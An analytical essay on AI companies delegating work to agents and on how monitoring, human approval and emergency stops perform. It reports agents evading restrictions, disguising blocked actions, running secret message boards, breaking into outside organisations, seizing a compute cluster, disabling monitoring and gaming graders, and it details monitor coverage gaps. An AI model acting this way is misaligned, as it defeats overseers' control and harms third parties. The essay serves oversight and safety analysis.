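Pistillo and colleagues argue that companies hand three functions to AI agents at different speeds. Agents do the work, review other agents' work, and may eventually make the decisions that direct and authorise it.

The companies have gone furthest in delegating coding and research work to their systems. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and by November OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. But an agent's workday may produce much less or much more than a researcher's. OpenAI also publishes how often its agents succeed at different kinds of research task, but it doesn't give automation levels, so nobody can directly compare those success rates with Anthropic's 26%.

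Review has moved quickly too. By Pistillo and colleagues' estimate, less than 0.01% of agents' activity reaches a human safety reviewer.

Decision-making has shifted from people to AI systems less than other work has. Pistillo and colleagues divide decisions into two kinds: setting the direction of research, such as choosing which experiments to run, and authorising steps that would be serious or hard to reverse, such as starting a costly training run or releasing a model. They find early signs that the first kind is shifting. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people did little except choose the overall direction.

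People still control consequential go/no-go decisions. The body of the report says so, and this fits both Epoch AI's definition of level 4 and the companies' policies. The report's summary suggests otherwise, treating the 26% as a sign that companies are increasingly delegating safety assessments and decisions to deploy models. The 26% is good evidence that agents make many of the small choices within a task, but little evidence that they decide what Anthropic releases.

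Anthropic's figure of 26% for the share of tasks Claude leads could describe projects that all keep people involved, or it could include some, up to about a quarter, in which Claude leads every task and which may run almost without people. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report the level of automation for each kind of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. On 16 November, a California state agency recommended requiring companies to report automation levels.

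Pistillo and colleagues worry more about agents that help build their own successors. An agent with goals its developer didn't intend could pass them on by influencing the next model's training, and could hide the problem by sabotaging the tests. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but developers can't confidently rule it out by testing. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which standard tests failed to distinguish the company's production models from models deliberately trained to misbehave.

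Frontier companies reportedly expect to finish handing research over to AI agents in 2027 or 2028. That forecast does not distinguish between what agents will be able to do and what companies will let them do. A company with a fully capable automated researcher could still require people to make every launch decision. Pistillo and colleagues want such a company to publish a list of the decisions it will never delegate, and suggest including those about large training runs, internal deployments and shutdowns. Anthropic told investors in November that it was considering requiring human approval for "certain decisions", but it hasn't said which ones.

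### Why companies loosen the limits

Requiring a person's approval slows a system down. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic finding that Claude spends "around 80%" of its time in working sessions waiting for a person to respond. If a session lasts ten hours and the agent waits for eight, removing the waits would cut the session to two hours. Speeding up the agent instead would save at most two hours, because the eight hours of waiting would remain. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science, which says that once most of a process is fast, its slowest remaining part sets the pace.

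The pressure to remove people from approvals therefore grows as the agents get better. A company can relieve some of this pressure and still require approval by having one engineer supervise several agents in turn, since an idle agent wastes little. Each task takes just as long, but the company gets more done. This also divides the engineer's attention, and eventually the engineer has more requests than time to read them.

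### OpenAI's long-running model

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave a limited number of staff a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that it then failed in ways the company's tests before deployment had missed. When the model hit a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user.

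In one case, OpenAI had the model compete in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to post them publicly. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a way around the restriction meant to keep it offline, then published its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

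In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing, but explained this in its comments to the user.

These failures call for different safeguards. A rule requiring a person to approve anything the model published might have stopped the contest entry, if the model couldn't get around that rule too. The second failure is harder to prevent because the model split a forbidden action into steps that each looked harmless, and a person approving them one at a time might have accepted them all.

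OpenAI paused access to the model and changed four things:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better, after finding that its models tended to lose track of them during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task, and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect a long session and see where the monitor had stepped in.

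The system needs a person's approval only when the monitor detects a problem. It then pauses, and the user decides whether to continue.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by putting the model back into a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on the machine, but it timed out before it ran. OpenAI then restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

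Pausing was the right response, and OpenAI could do it easily because few people were using the model. The evidence for the new safeguards is weaker than it looks, since OpenAI tested them by replaying the same failures it had designed them around, which couldn't show how they would handle something new. The 20 July report also covered only this deployment, and the next day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

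### How small risks add up

Even an agent that never disguises anything becomes risky over a long enough task. Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious error, and one error doesn't make another more or less likely. The chance that 1,000 actions all avoid a serious error is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one serious error is about 63%.

| Chance of serious error per action | After 100 actions | After 1,000 actions | After 10,000 actions |
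|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

An agent that works ten times as long has to be about ten times as reliable at each step to keep the same overall risk. A company that lets its agent run for a day instead of an hour has therefore loosened its limits a great deal, even if the same actions still need approval.

Requiring a person's approval helps if reviewers are good at spotting errors. A reviewer who caught nine errors in ten would reduce the 63% chance of at least one error to about 10%. But at 30 seconds per action, reviewing 1,000 actions would take more than eight hours, about the time the company hoped to save.

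Real errors are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands its instructions may make the same mistake fifty times in one task and none in the next nineteen. Fewer tasks then go wrong than you would expect from the table, but those that do contain many errors. Persistence, by contrast, raises the risk. If a barrier stops 99% of an agent's attempts to bypass it, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An agent that learns from each failure will have a higher chance.

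Companies can have software check each action instead. Soni reports that Anthropic screens every action by the agents on its main internal platform, where about 30,000 were running at any one time in August. That month, the screening blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in total. This figure includes false alarms and leaves out anything the screening missed, so it isn't an error rate. Screening of this kind might also miss a series of steps that look harmless individually but are harmful together.

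### How well people approve

Requiring a person's approval offers little more protection than not requiring it if the person approves everything. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that the average user spent 20 hours a week with it. If the agent asked for approval every two minutes, that user would answer 600 requests a week, and almost anyone would read the later ones less carefully than the first.

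Reviewers may also struggle to judge what they read. Pistillo and colleagues quote a warning Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

In a 2026 experiment, three Anthropic researchers, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, studied how AI agents influence experts' judgement about research. They secretly assigned each agent an option to favour, and the participants chose that option 86% of the time. Economists have long suspected that something similar happens in human organisations. In 1997, Aghion and Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which often belongs to whoever prepares the options.

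The 86% figure is a reason for concern, but Pistillo and colleagues don't say how often people would have chosen the same option without the agent. If the two options were equally good, people would have picked the one the agent favoured about half the time anyway, and following the agent would have done no harm. The result would be much more alarming if the agent had persuaded people to choose a clearly worse option.

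A company could test how well its staff review an AI system's proposals by hiding flawed ones among the real ones and counting how many the staff reject. American airports do something similar by showing images of fictitious weapons on security screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo Research has tested the automatic reviewers in Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents by planting failures in records of real work. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind for the people who back up such reviewers.

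The test would take little time or money, but a small one would give only a rough answer. If staff rejected 45 of 50 flawed proposals, their true rejection rate could plausibly be from about 78% to 97%. Staff who suspected a test would also pay closer attention than usual, so the result would probably overstate how often they normally reject flawed proposals.

Until companies run such tests, it makes sense to ask people for fewer approvals and give them more time for each. For example, an agent could edit its own copy of the code without approval, but would need a person's approval to publish something, delete live data, start more than a few other agents or weaken the monitoring.

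### Who sets the limit for another company's model

Many organisations now face this choice with agents that run on another company's model. Anthropic surveyed organisations about their plans for 2026 and found that 57% already used agents for work with several stages, including 16% that used them across several teams, and that 81% planned to take on more complex uses. Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in showing that they are popular. The figures also don't measure autonomy, since an agent that stopped for approval after every stage would still count towards the 57%.

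*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compares giving the last word to the provider, the company that makes the model, with giving it to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The argument for the provider is that it knows most about what the model can do and how it fails. A deployer such as a bank knows its contracts, its regulators and which of its systems are live, and it has to answer to its customers when an agent makes a bad payment. Wang warns that control by the provider can mean "authority without consequence".

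Wang argues that the provider should decide whether a dangerous model is safe enough to release and what it can do, while the deployer should decide whether a particular action may go ahead. Wang finds partial support for this in existing rules. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 26, the deployer organises that oversight with its own staff, monitors the system and keeps its logs. The risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, is voluntary and leaves more to each organisation's own tolerance for risk. Wang works for Ond Holdings and argues for a particular system of recording and approving agents' actions, so the preference for deployers isn't neutral, but the division of labour still makes sense.

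Deciding which company should provide a control is harder when more than two are involved. When Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, the maker of the underlying model couldn't have known that the database was live. The customer knew, but Replit was in the best position to block the agent, as it later did. The company that can both recognise and block a dangerous action should have to provide the control, even if another company makes the final choice.

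Customers can loosen many of the limits that providers set. Anthropic, for example, lets people who use Claude Code's automatic approval choose which kinds of action to block and which exceptions to make. This is reasonable when the customer would suffer most of the harm from a bad choice, but much less so when the agent can attack an outsider's systems, because the customer who removed the limit may lose very little. Under Wang's principle that authority should follow the consequences, neither the provider nor the customer has a good claim to make the final decision in that case. The provider should fix such limits so that no customer can switch them off.

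A frontier developer that uses its own model internally is both provider and deployer. Tarn's customers could insist on approving each change even if Tarn thought it unnecessary, but no other company was involved to object when Tarn dropped the approval requirement for its own engineers.

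## Whether failures are detected in time

Once Tarn stopped having a person approve every change, it had to rely on noticing mistakes afterwards. Its logs recorded that the agent had used a password, but not what the agent had read. A warning is useful only if it arrives in time to limit the damage and somebody understands it.

### Where warnings come from

The earliest warnings come from tests run before a model goes into use. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that these tests can't catch every failure, because some appear only when a model handles the full range of real requests. OpenAI's long-running model, for instance, failed in ways that the company's tests had missed.

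Models are also getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour in response, as Pistillo and colleagues note. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it will pass the test and then misbehave in use. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake the real world for a test. In one of Anthropic's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

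Automated monitoring checks what a model does in real work, at volumes too large for staff to read. Usually another AI model reads the agent's actions, and often its reasoning, and flags anything suspicious. Monitoring misses activity in places where it isn't running. Anthropic's published figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI claims to monitor most settings, not all. A monitor may also share blind spots with the agent it watches, especially if a company builds both from the same model. Agents can sometimes avoid monitoring altogether. Pistillo and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's agents launched other agents with monitoring disabled.

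Staff can notice odd behavior that nobody thought to test for. In February, Anthropic saw a model in training write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The notes were a sign that the model was learning to please its graders rather than do the work, and Anthropic threw away three days of training to remove the habit. But people also dismiss valid warnings. Anthropic later found that its reviewers had treated some correct flags about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

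Sheahan used AI models to search real conversations for users' complaints about a model's failures and work out what had gone wrong. This method can't detect failures that users enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery, or failures in tests that have no user.

Outsiders can detect a failure only when its effects reach beyond the company, and some notice more than others. Hugging Face detected and contained the July break-in itself, and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. But the three organisations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing, according to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*.

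Audits come last. Auditors know what they're looking for and can search everything the company has kept, but by then the harm may be months old.

### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

OpenAI had its first warning of the Hugging Face incident in May. The table follows OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What happened on the company's side |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a message for others in a shared software service | Training continued |
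| Late May | Some reached the internet without permission | One internal team saw this, and saw an agent using the messages |
| 4–5 July | Their heavy use knocked the service out | Security staff opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service |
| 8 July | They got back online and started a new message board | Hacking tests had resumed |
| 11–12 July | They broke into Hugging Face | No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning in these tests |
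| 19–20 July | They took control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and anyone understanding what it meant. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or grasp why communication between the agents mattered. They fixed the security problems they could see. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the agents' messages, but nobody had dealt with the reason the agents wrote them, and the agents soon started writing them again. Responders had also missed a chance on 27 June, when they traced suspicious activity to a hacking test and let it continue.

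OpenAI already had monitors that could read a model's reasoning. It used them on many of its largest training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on these tests, which also lacked the protections that customers' versions have. It says its present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The system would probably do so if the July incident were repeated. However, OpenAI had already improved its monitoring methods with hindsight from that incident, so the result is weaker evidence that the system would catch a failure nobody has seen before.

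Paging someone earlier would also have helped only if that person understood the alert. The team that saw the activity in May had much of the same information, and nothing came of it. I would therefore call the incident a failure of organisation as much as of technology, and OpenAI partly accepts this in its response. The company is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a run. Detection has become faster. In September, a monitor flagged another agent's escape within 15 minutes, though stopping the run took longer.

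One useful warning sign was available without any monitoring. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents stuck on a task that may be impossible have more reason to look for a way around it, and a company can find such tasks by checking which ones its models have never solved. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution before they start.

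### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic had records that nobody had searched, rather than a warning it had misunderstood. Before July, it monitored some high-risk tests live, but mostly it waited until tests had finished and then ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts (the records of what a model did in each session).

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts, which uncovered three intrusions. Anthropic used AI agents for the search because it wanted to disclose quickly, and they missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. That set contained a fourth intrusion, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic came across the set in August while gathering material METR had requested, so the request improved the search before METR reported anything.

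The Next Web describes a far larger sweep of about 481 million transcripts, from which Anthropic selected 9.2 million, or roughly 2%, for closer review. It says this sweep found all four intrusions, while Anthropic says the first three came from the smaller search and the fourth from the material for METR. Either way, Anthropic had overlooked a break-in for about seven months, even though it could search hundreds of millions of records.

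Finding failures after the fact depends on what records the company has kept. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors had access to models without the usual blocking. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the record of flagged exchanges, so no reviewer saw them. Anthropic could find them later only by going back to the raw transcripts.

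Anthropic has since built a monitor that can block an attempt to escape a test, end the task, and alert a person. This is better than searching for escape attempts afterwards, at least for the kinds the monitor can detect.

### Late notice to the people affected

Victims don't know to change their passwords or check their own records until somebody tells them. The Record reported that Anthropic had not yet reached one of the three organisations involved when it published its July findings.

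Australian authorities also received late notice. An OpenAI agent got past restrictions on the Medicare statistics portal in June, but OpenAI began its wider investigation only on 19 July, when it was already too late for a prompt warning. Notice was also late for a German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. Fortune reported in September, in an article Pistillo and colleagues cite, that OpenAI had stayed quiet about the incident for weeks.

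Better monitoring helps a company discover an intrusion sooner, but the company may then delay telling the victim while it decides what to say. It can avoid this second delay by warning the victim privately on the first day and finishing its investigation afterwards. Anthropic had notified every agency involved and briefed the White House by the time it published a further set of cases in October, some of which involved American government websites, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

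### How many flags people read

Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, or one to two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts. From these figures, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts.

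Whether 50 is too few depends on how many flags matter, which nobody outside Anthropic knows. The next table assumes that one transcript in a million contains a serious failure and that the monitors flag 90% of those transcripts. Both figures are invented.

| Each week | If monitors flag two per thousand | If monitors flag one per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 50 million | 100 million |
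| Serious failures (assumed) | 50 | 100 |
| Serious failures flagged (assumed 90%) | 45 | 90 |
| Serious failures missed | 5 | 10 |
| Share of the 100,000 flags that are serious | 0.045%, or 1 in about 2,200 | 0.09%, or 1 in about 1,100 |

Even with a good monitor, more than 99.9% of the flags would concern something minor or harmless. When real cases are very rare, false alarms far outnumber them even if the false alarm rate is low.

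Software filters the flags and AI models summarise them before people choose their 50 transcripts. If people chose at random from the flags instead, they would come across a serious failure about once every 22 to 44 weeks. If the sorting made a serious flag 100 times as likely to reach a person as any other, reviewers would see two to four serious failures a week, but over 40 others would still go unread. With perfect sorting, they could read all 45 of the flagged failures in the first column and 50 of the 90 in the second.

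Almost everything therefore depends on the sorting. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries or the human review. I'd want to see those evaluations before more reviewers are added.

The assumed 90% is plausible. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude judged the safety of each of its own conversations. It flagged 78% of those that a stronger monitor considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations. But the method detects misuse by customers rather than misbehaviour by an agent, and harmful conversations that both monitors missed wouldn't lower its detection rates. A false alarm rate of 1% would also be far too high for the internal platform, where it would produce 500,000 to a million false alarms a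 week.

Reviewers usually read a transcript within a week of the session, which is soon enough to learn from a mistake but too late to interrupt it. The delay could be much longer in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 flags at once, which would take almost two years to clear at 50 a week. They accept that a company would speed up in a crisis, though nobody knows by how much.

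### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring agents adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing power used to run them. A company that spent $100 million on that computing power would spend about another $20 million on monitoring. The 20% is an average, and OpenAI says the cost varies a great deal between kinds of work.

OpenAI saves a lot of computing power by not examining everything equally closely. Lightweight detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to slower, more compute-intensive AI investigators, which look at the whole sequence of actions. The investigators therefore never review anything the detectors miss. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of concern.

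Self-assessment takes less compute than many other methods because the model has already processed the conversation and needs only a short instruction and a few words of output. Zhang and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't found. It seems a poor choice as the only check on an agent that might be hiding something, since the agent would be reporting on itself.

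Human review costs more. If a reviewer needed 15 minutes for each flag, reading all 100,000 would take 25,000 hours a week, the full-time work of about 625 people. About 63 people could read a tenth of them, which would be 200 times as many as now. A large company could afford that, although tired reviewers working through thousands of harmless transcripts might miss a lot.

Outsiders have had little chance to check how much companies spend on this. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was supposed to verify how much computing power went to safety, but that this part was dropped midway.

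Tarn's decision to save on logs looked sensible during training, when nothing had gone wrong. Most companies have to decide what to record at that stage.

### How grading decides what leaders hear

Executives hear about the events that software or staff have graded as serious and don't read the transcripts themselves, so they may never learn of a serious problem that was graded as minor.

A monitor's results can be accurate and reassuring but cover only part of what a company's agents do. According to AI News's summary of OpenAI's figures, the company's monitor for internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months. Around 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none reached the highest level. OpenAI published these results in March. By July, agents in tests that OpenAI's monitors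 didn't cover had broken into another company.

Grading each event separately can also hide a pattern. One agent leaving a note for another may deserve a low grade. But OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that helped produce the model behind the break-in. Leaders could have learned this from a weekly count of minor events, even if no single event deserved their attention.

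Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record each decision to classify an incident as minor and who made it. These records would be particularly useful after a serious failure, when investigators could check whether earlier signs had been rated minor. They would also give staff a reason to overrate incidents to protect themselves, which companies would have to watch for.

Anthropic's October report is a good example of publicly disclosing less serious incidents. It describes cases in which Claude submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions. Anthropic judged these much less severe than the earlier intrusions, with minimal real-world effects. The report omits the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That reason is sound, but the omissions prevent readers from checking the severity rating themselves.

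Legal duties to report an incident generally begin when the company learns of it, as The Next Web points out, so no deadline for reporting Claude's January intrusion could have started until August. A company that searches its records carefully will therefore have more to report than one that doesn't, and will look worse. OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. That would settle some arguments about which events are serious enough to report, but it wouldn't require companies to look for them. Legislators could add a duty to keep full records of high-risk tests and search them at fixed intervals.

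### Counting the failures nobody noticed

A company can report how many flags its monitoring raised, how many of those a person read, and how many turned out to be serious. Even an honest company doesn't know how many failures raised no flag, so it can't report that number. OpenAI has acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure how often its monitor misses problems in ordinary use, according to IT Brief UK.

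Reading unflagged transcripts at random won't solve this. Under the assumptions in the table, the monitors miss one serious failure in every 10 million transcripts. To have a 95% chance of finding one, reviewers would need to read about 30 million transcripts, which would take more than 11,000 years at 50 a week.

Planting failures is much more practical, as a company could do to test its human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues propose spreading deliberate flaws throughout the agents' work and counting how many both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. American clinical laboratories already have to process samples whose correct results only the regulator knows. The flaws should also go into work that no monitor covers, because a test confined to monitored work would have given OpenAI a good score in June.

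Even a good score would provide little information about kinds of failure that the testers hadn't imagined. In May, for example, they might not have imagined a secret message board.

The company also shouldn't choose all the flaws itself, because it could unintentionally pick easy ones. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that embedded evaluators test whether monitors cover all internal deployment, whether they would detect an agent that had set itself up outside the company's control, and whether they can be trusted. Evaluators with that access could choose which flaws to plant and where. The company could then immediately publish the share of flaws that went undetected, and withhold the details until it had closed the gaps.

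## When a system must be stopped, and who stops it

When Tarn's customer complained in November, the engineer on call could end only that customer's session, while every other copy of the agent kept running. A company has to decide in advance who may order each kind of stop and what must happen before work resumes.

### Five kinds of stop

Blocking an action prevents a single step, such as deleting a file, and lets the agent carry on. Ending a job stops one task or batch of tasks. Withdrawing access takes a model away from some or all of its users. Pausing a training run stops the model's development but lets the company resume it later. Abandoning a model ends its development permanently. The table describes roughly how these stops work, based mostly on OpenAI's practice.

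| Kind of stop | Typical trigger | Who may order it | What permits a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an action | A filter rates the action as risky | Software, under rules that staff set | A person approves the action, or the agent takes a permitted route |
| Ending a job | A likely breach of a security boundary | Monitoring software or on-call staff | Staff show that the alarm was false, or fix the flaw |
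| Withdrawing access | Repeated failures or misuse | Executives | New safeguards catch the earlier failures in tests |
| Pausing a training run | A serious incident, or doubt that the safeguards match the model's abilities | On-call staff after an alert; senior leaders for a long pause | Staff repair the safeguards and test them against attack |
| Abandoning a model | Behaviour the company doesn't trust itself to train away | Senior leaders | Nothing; the company trains another model differently |

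According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

The conditions for restarting a system matter as much as the conditions for stopping it. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in early July without finding out why its agents had been leaving one another messages, and the agents soon got back online. It would have been better to require an explanation for the messages before restarting the tests.

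### The 30-minute rule

A mandatory stop rule requires staff to stop an activity in specified situations, without first having to persuade anyone. OpenAI described its current rule in August 2026. When there is a top-priority alert, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring that raises these alerts covers reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

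The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so a team that is 90% sure an alarm is false is still supposed to pause. Under this rule, if the alert had ranked high enough, the responders who let a suspicious hacking test continue on 27 June would have had to prove that nothing was wrong.

Software can do a lot in 30 minutes, though. OpenAI allows itself up to another 30 minutes to issue an alert after its monitoring detects a concern, so an agent could run for an hour even if everyone met their targets. The rule also depends on people doing what the company expects of them.

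A strict rule also leaves a lot of discretion to whoever decides whether its condition has been met. OpenAI has promised to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported in July that some experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might mean OpenAI had already crossed its own red lines. OpenAI first applied the Critical threshold in August, to Astra, which was not involved in the break-in.

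### The delay on 20 September

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models got online from a training environment that was supposed to be closed. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically, but TechSpot reports that it continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) says the delay also drew attention in Washington, where lawmakers were already pushing for AI "kill switches".

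The model had about two hours and 48 minutes before the run ended. Detection took the first 15 minutes. The rest went on deciding to stop the run and stopping it, and TechSpot's account doesn't separate the two. Staff may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked, in which case they needed a clear signal that the job was still running. Or they may have known it hadn't worked and struggled to end the run, in which case they needed a better way to stop it.

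OpenAI announced a better off switch in November. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works. Depending on the severity of a problem, the monitoring system either alerts staff or orders a pause itself by sending the job's identification number to Control Room. A job must request permission each time the model is to produce more output, and Control Room's order makes the next request fail. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores recent permissions for a short time, and a stored permission can still work briefly after the order. OpenAI hopes to make the stop immediate.

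| Part of the delay | 20 September | With Control Room |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Up to 15 minutes | No change |
| Decision | Acknowledged after 3 minutes; time of the decision to stop unclear | None if the monitor orders the stop; up to 30 minutes if staff use all the time the August rule allows |
| Action | Automatic stop failed; a person later stopped the run | Up to 35 seconds |

If a monitor had ordered the stop as soon as it raised the alert, the model would have had less than 16 minutes before it was stopped. If staff had used their full half-hour, it would have had about 46 minutes. If nobody had decided to act for two and a half hours, Control Room would have saved almost nothing.

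Control Room also "fails closed", which means that if it breaks down or someone switches it off or tampers with it, all the jobs that depend on it lose permission to continue. This is a valuable protection against agents like those that took over one of OpenAI's research clusters in July, since disabling it would stop the agents too. But a fault in this one system could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research.

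Control Room covers every frontier research job, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. Customers' models run on separate systems with their own emergency procedures. Even when Control Room works perfectly, it stops only what the model produces next. It can't recall a message the agent has sent or erase a file the agent has copied to somebody else's server, and a program the agent has started may keep running until staff end it separately.

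### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause grew out of two smaller stops. In July it restricted its frontier models' use of tools in research clusters, but soon restored a limited way to run code. On 7 August it paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. By 18 August, it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

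| | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The July break-in and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability | The escape of 20 September |
| What OpenAI paused | Reinforcement learning on its next models, its largest planned run, and much work on Astra | Training and tests of its most capable models, and their internal use with tools |
| Length | Two weeks for the next models; longer for the rest | 11 days |
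| Condition for restarting | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence from smaller ones that the model was aligned | Proof that the repairs worked, and further simulated attacks |

Under the August restart conditions, OpenAI could let an ordinary job resume once it ran in a secure environment. For its largest run, OpenAI also wanted to see how models behaved in smaller training runs, because containing a badly behaved model through isolation doesn't make it behave better.

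Another model escaped 33 days after OpenAI announced its new security, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades were insufficient. The second escape did far less damage, and OpenAI noticed it in minutes rather than weeks, so the August security work was still worth doing. But OpenAI had both written the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them.

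In September it went further and abandoned the model involved. Instead of resuming the old training run, it planned a new one with more work on alignment. This was a sensible precaution, because further training might have taught the model to hide the behaviour rather than drop it. Anthropic did the same thing on a smaller scale in February, when it threw away three days of training.

OpenAI resumed frontier training and internal use on 1 October, without live internet access for training. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI may have fixed some of them by then, but an outside review before the restart would have been more reassuring than one published after it.

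OpenAI hasn't said how much either pause cost. In August it reported great cost and delays, and in September it lost 11 days of frontier training and whatever it had already spent on the abandoned model. It still released Astra on 3 September, between the two pauses. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. Anthropic was too confident when it said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. It had already disclosed three intrusions by Claude, and in October it cut off live internet access for its own tests.

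### Safety cases for training

Eight days after the September escape, OpenAI proposed safety cases in training. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that such a case covers a system only "in a given context". If staff give the model a new tool, for example, the context changes and the old argument may no longer apply.

The Chinese journalist 卜 describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing a training run in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team first explains how it will train the model to behave well, contain it, and monitor the run. Another employee then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the team must reply. Finally, senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

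This is more power than OpenAI's main policy gives its safety advisers over a product launch, where they can only make recommendations. But a veto is harder to use than it looks, because the reviewers are all company executives and at least one of them runs the research it would delay. The dissenting report may be the better protection, because a reviewer who approves a run after reading a clear warning can't later claim not to have known about the risk.

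A safety case can also help a company decide when to stop. A team might argue that its agents can't harm outsiders because they can't reach the internet. If somebody finds a way around that isolation, the argument fails for every run that relies on it. OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause all affected runs immediately when a new flaw might invalidate the case. They also call for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The automatic pause would not have helped on 20 September, because a person acknowledged the alert in three minutes and the run continued. An alert should stay open until somebody has recorded a decision and checked that the job has stopped.

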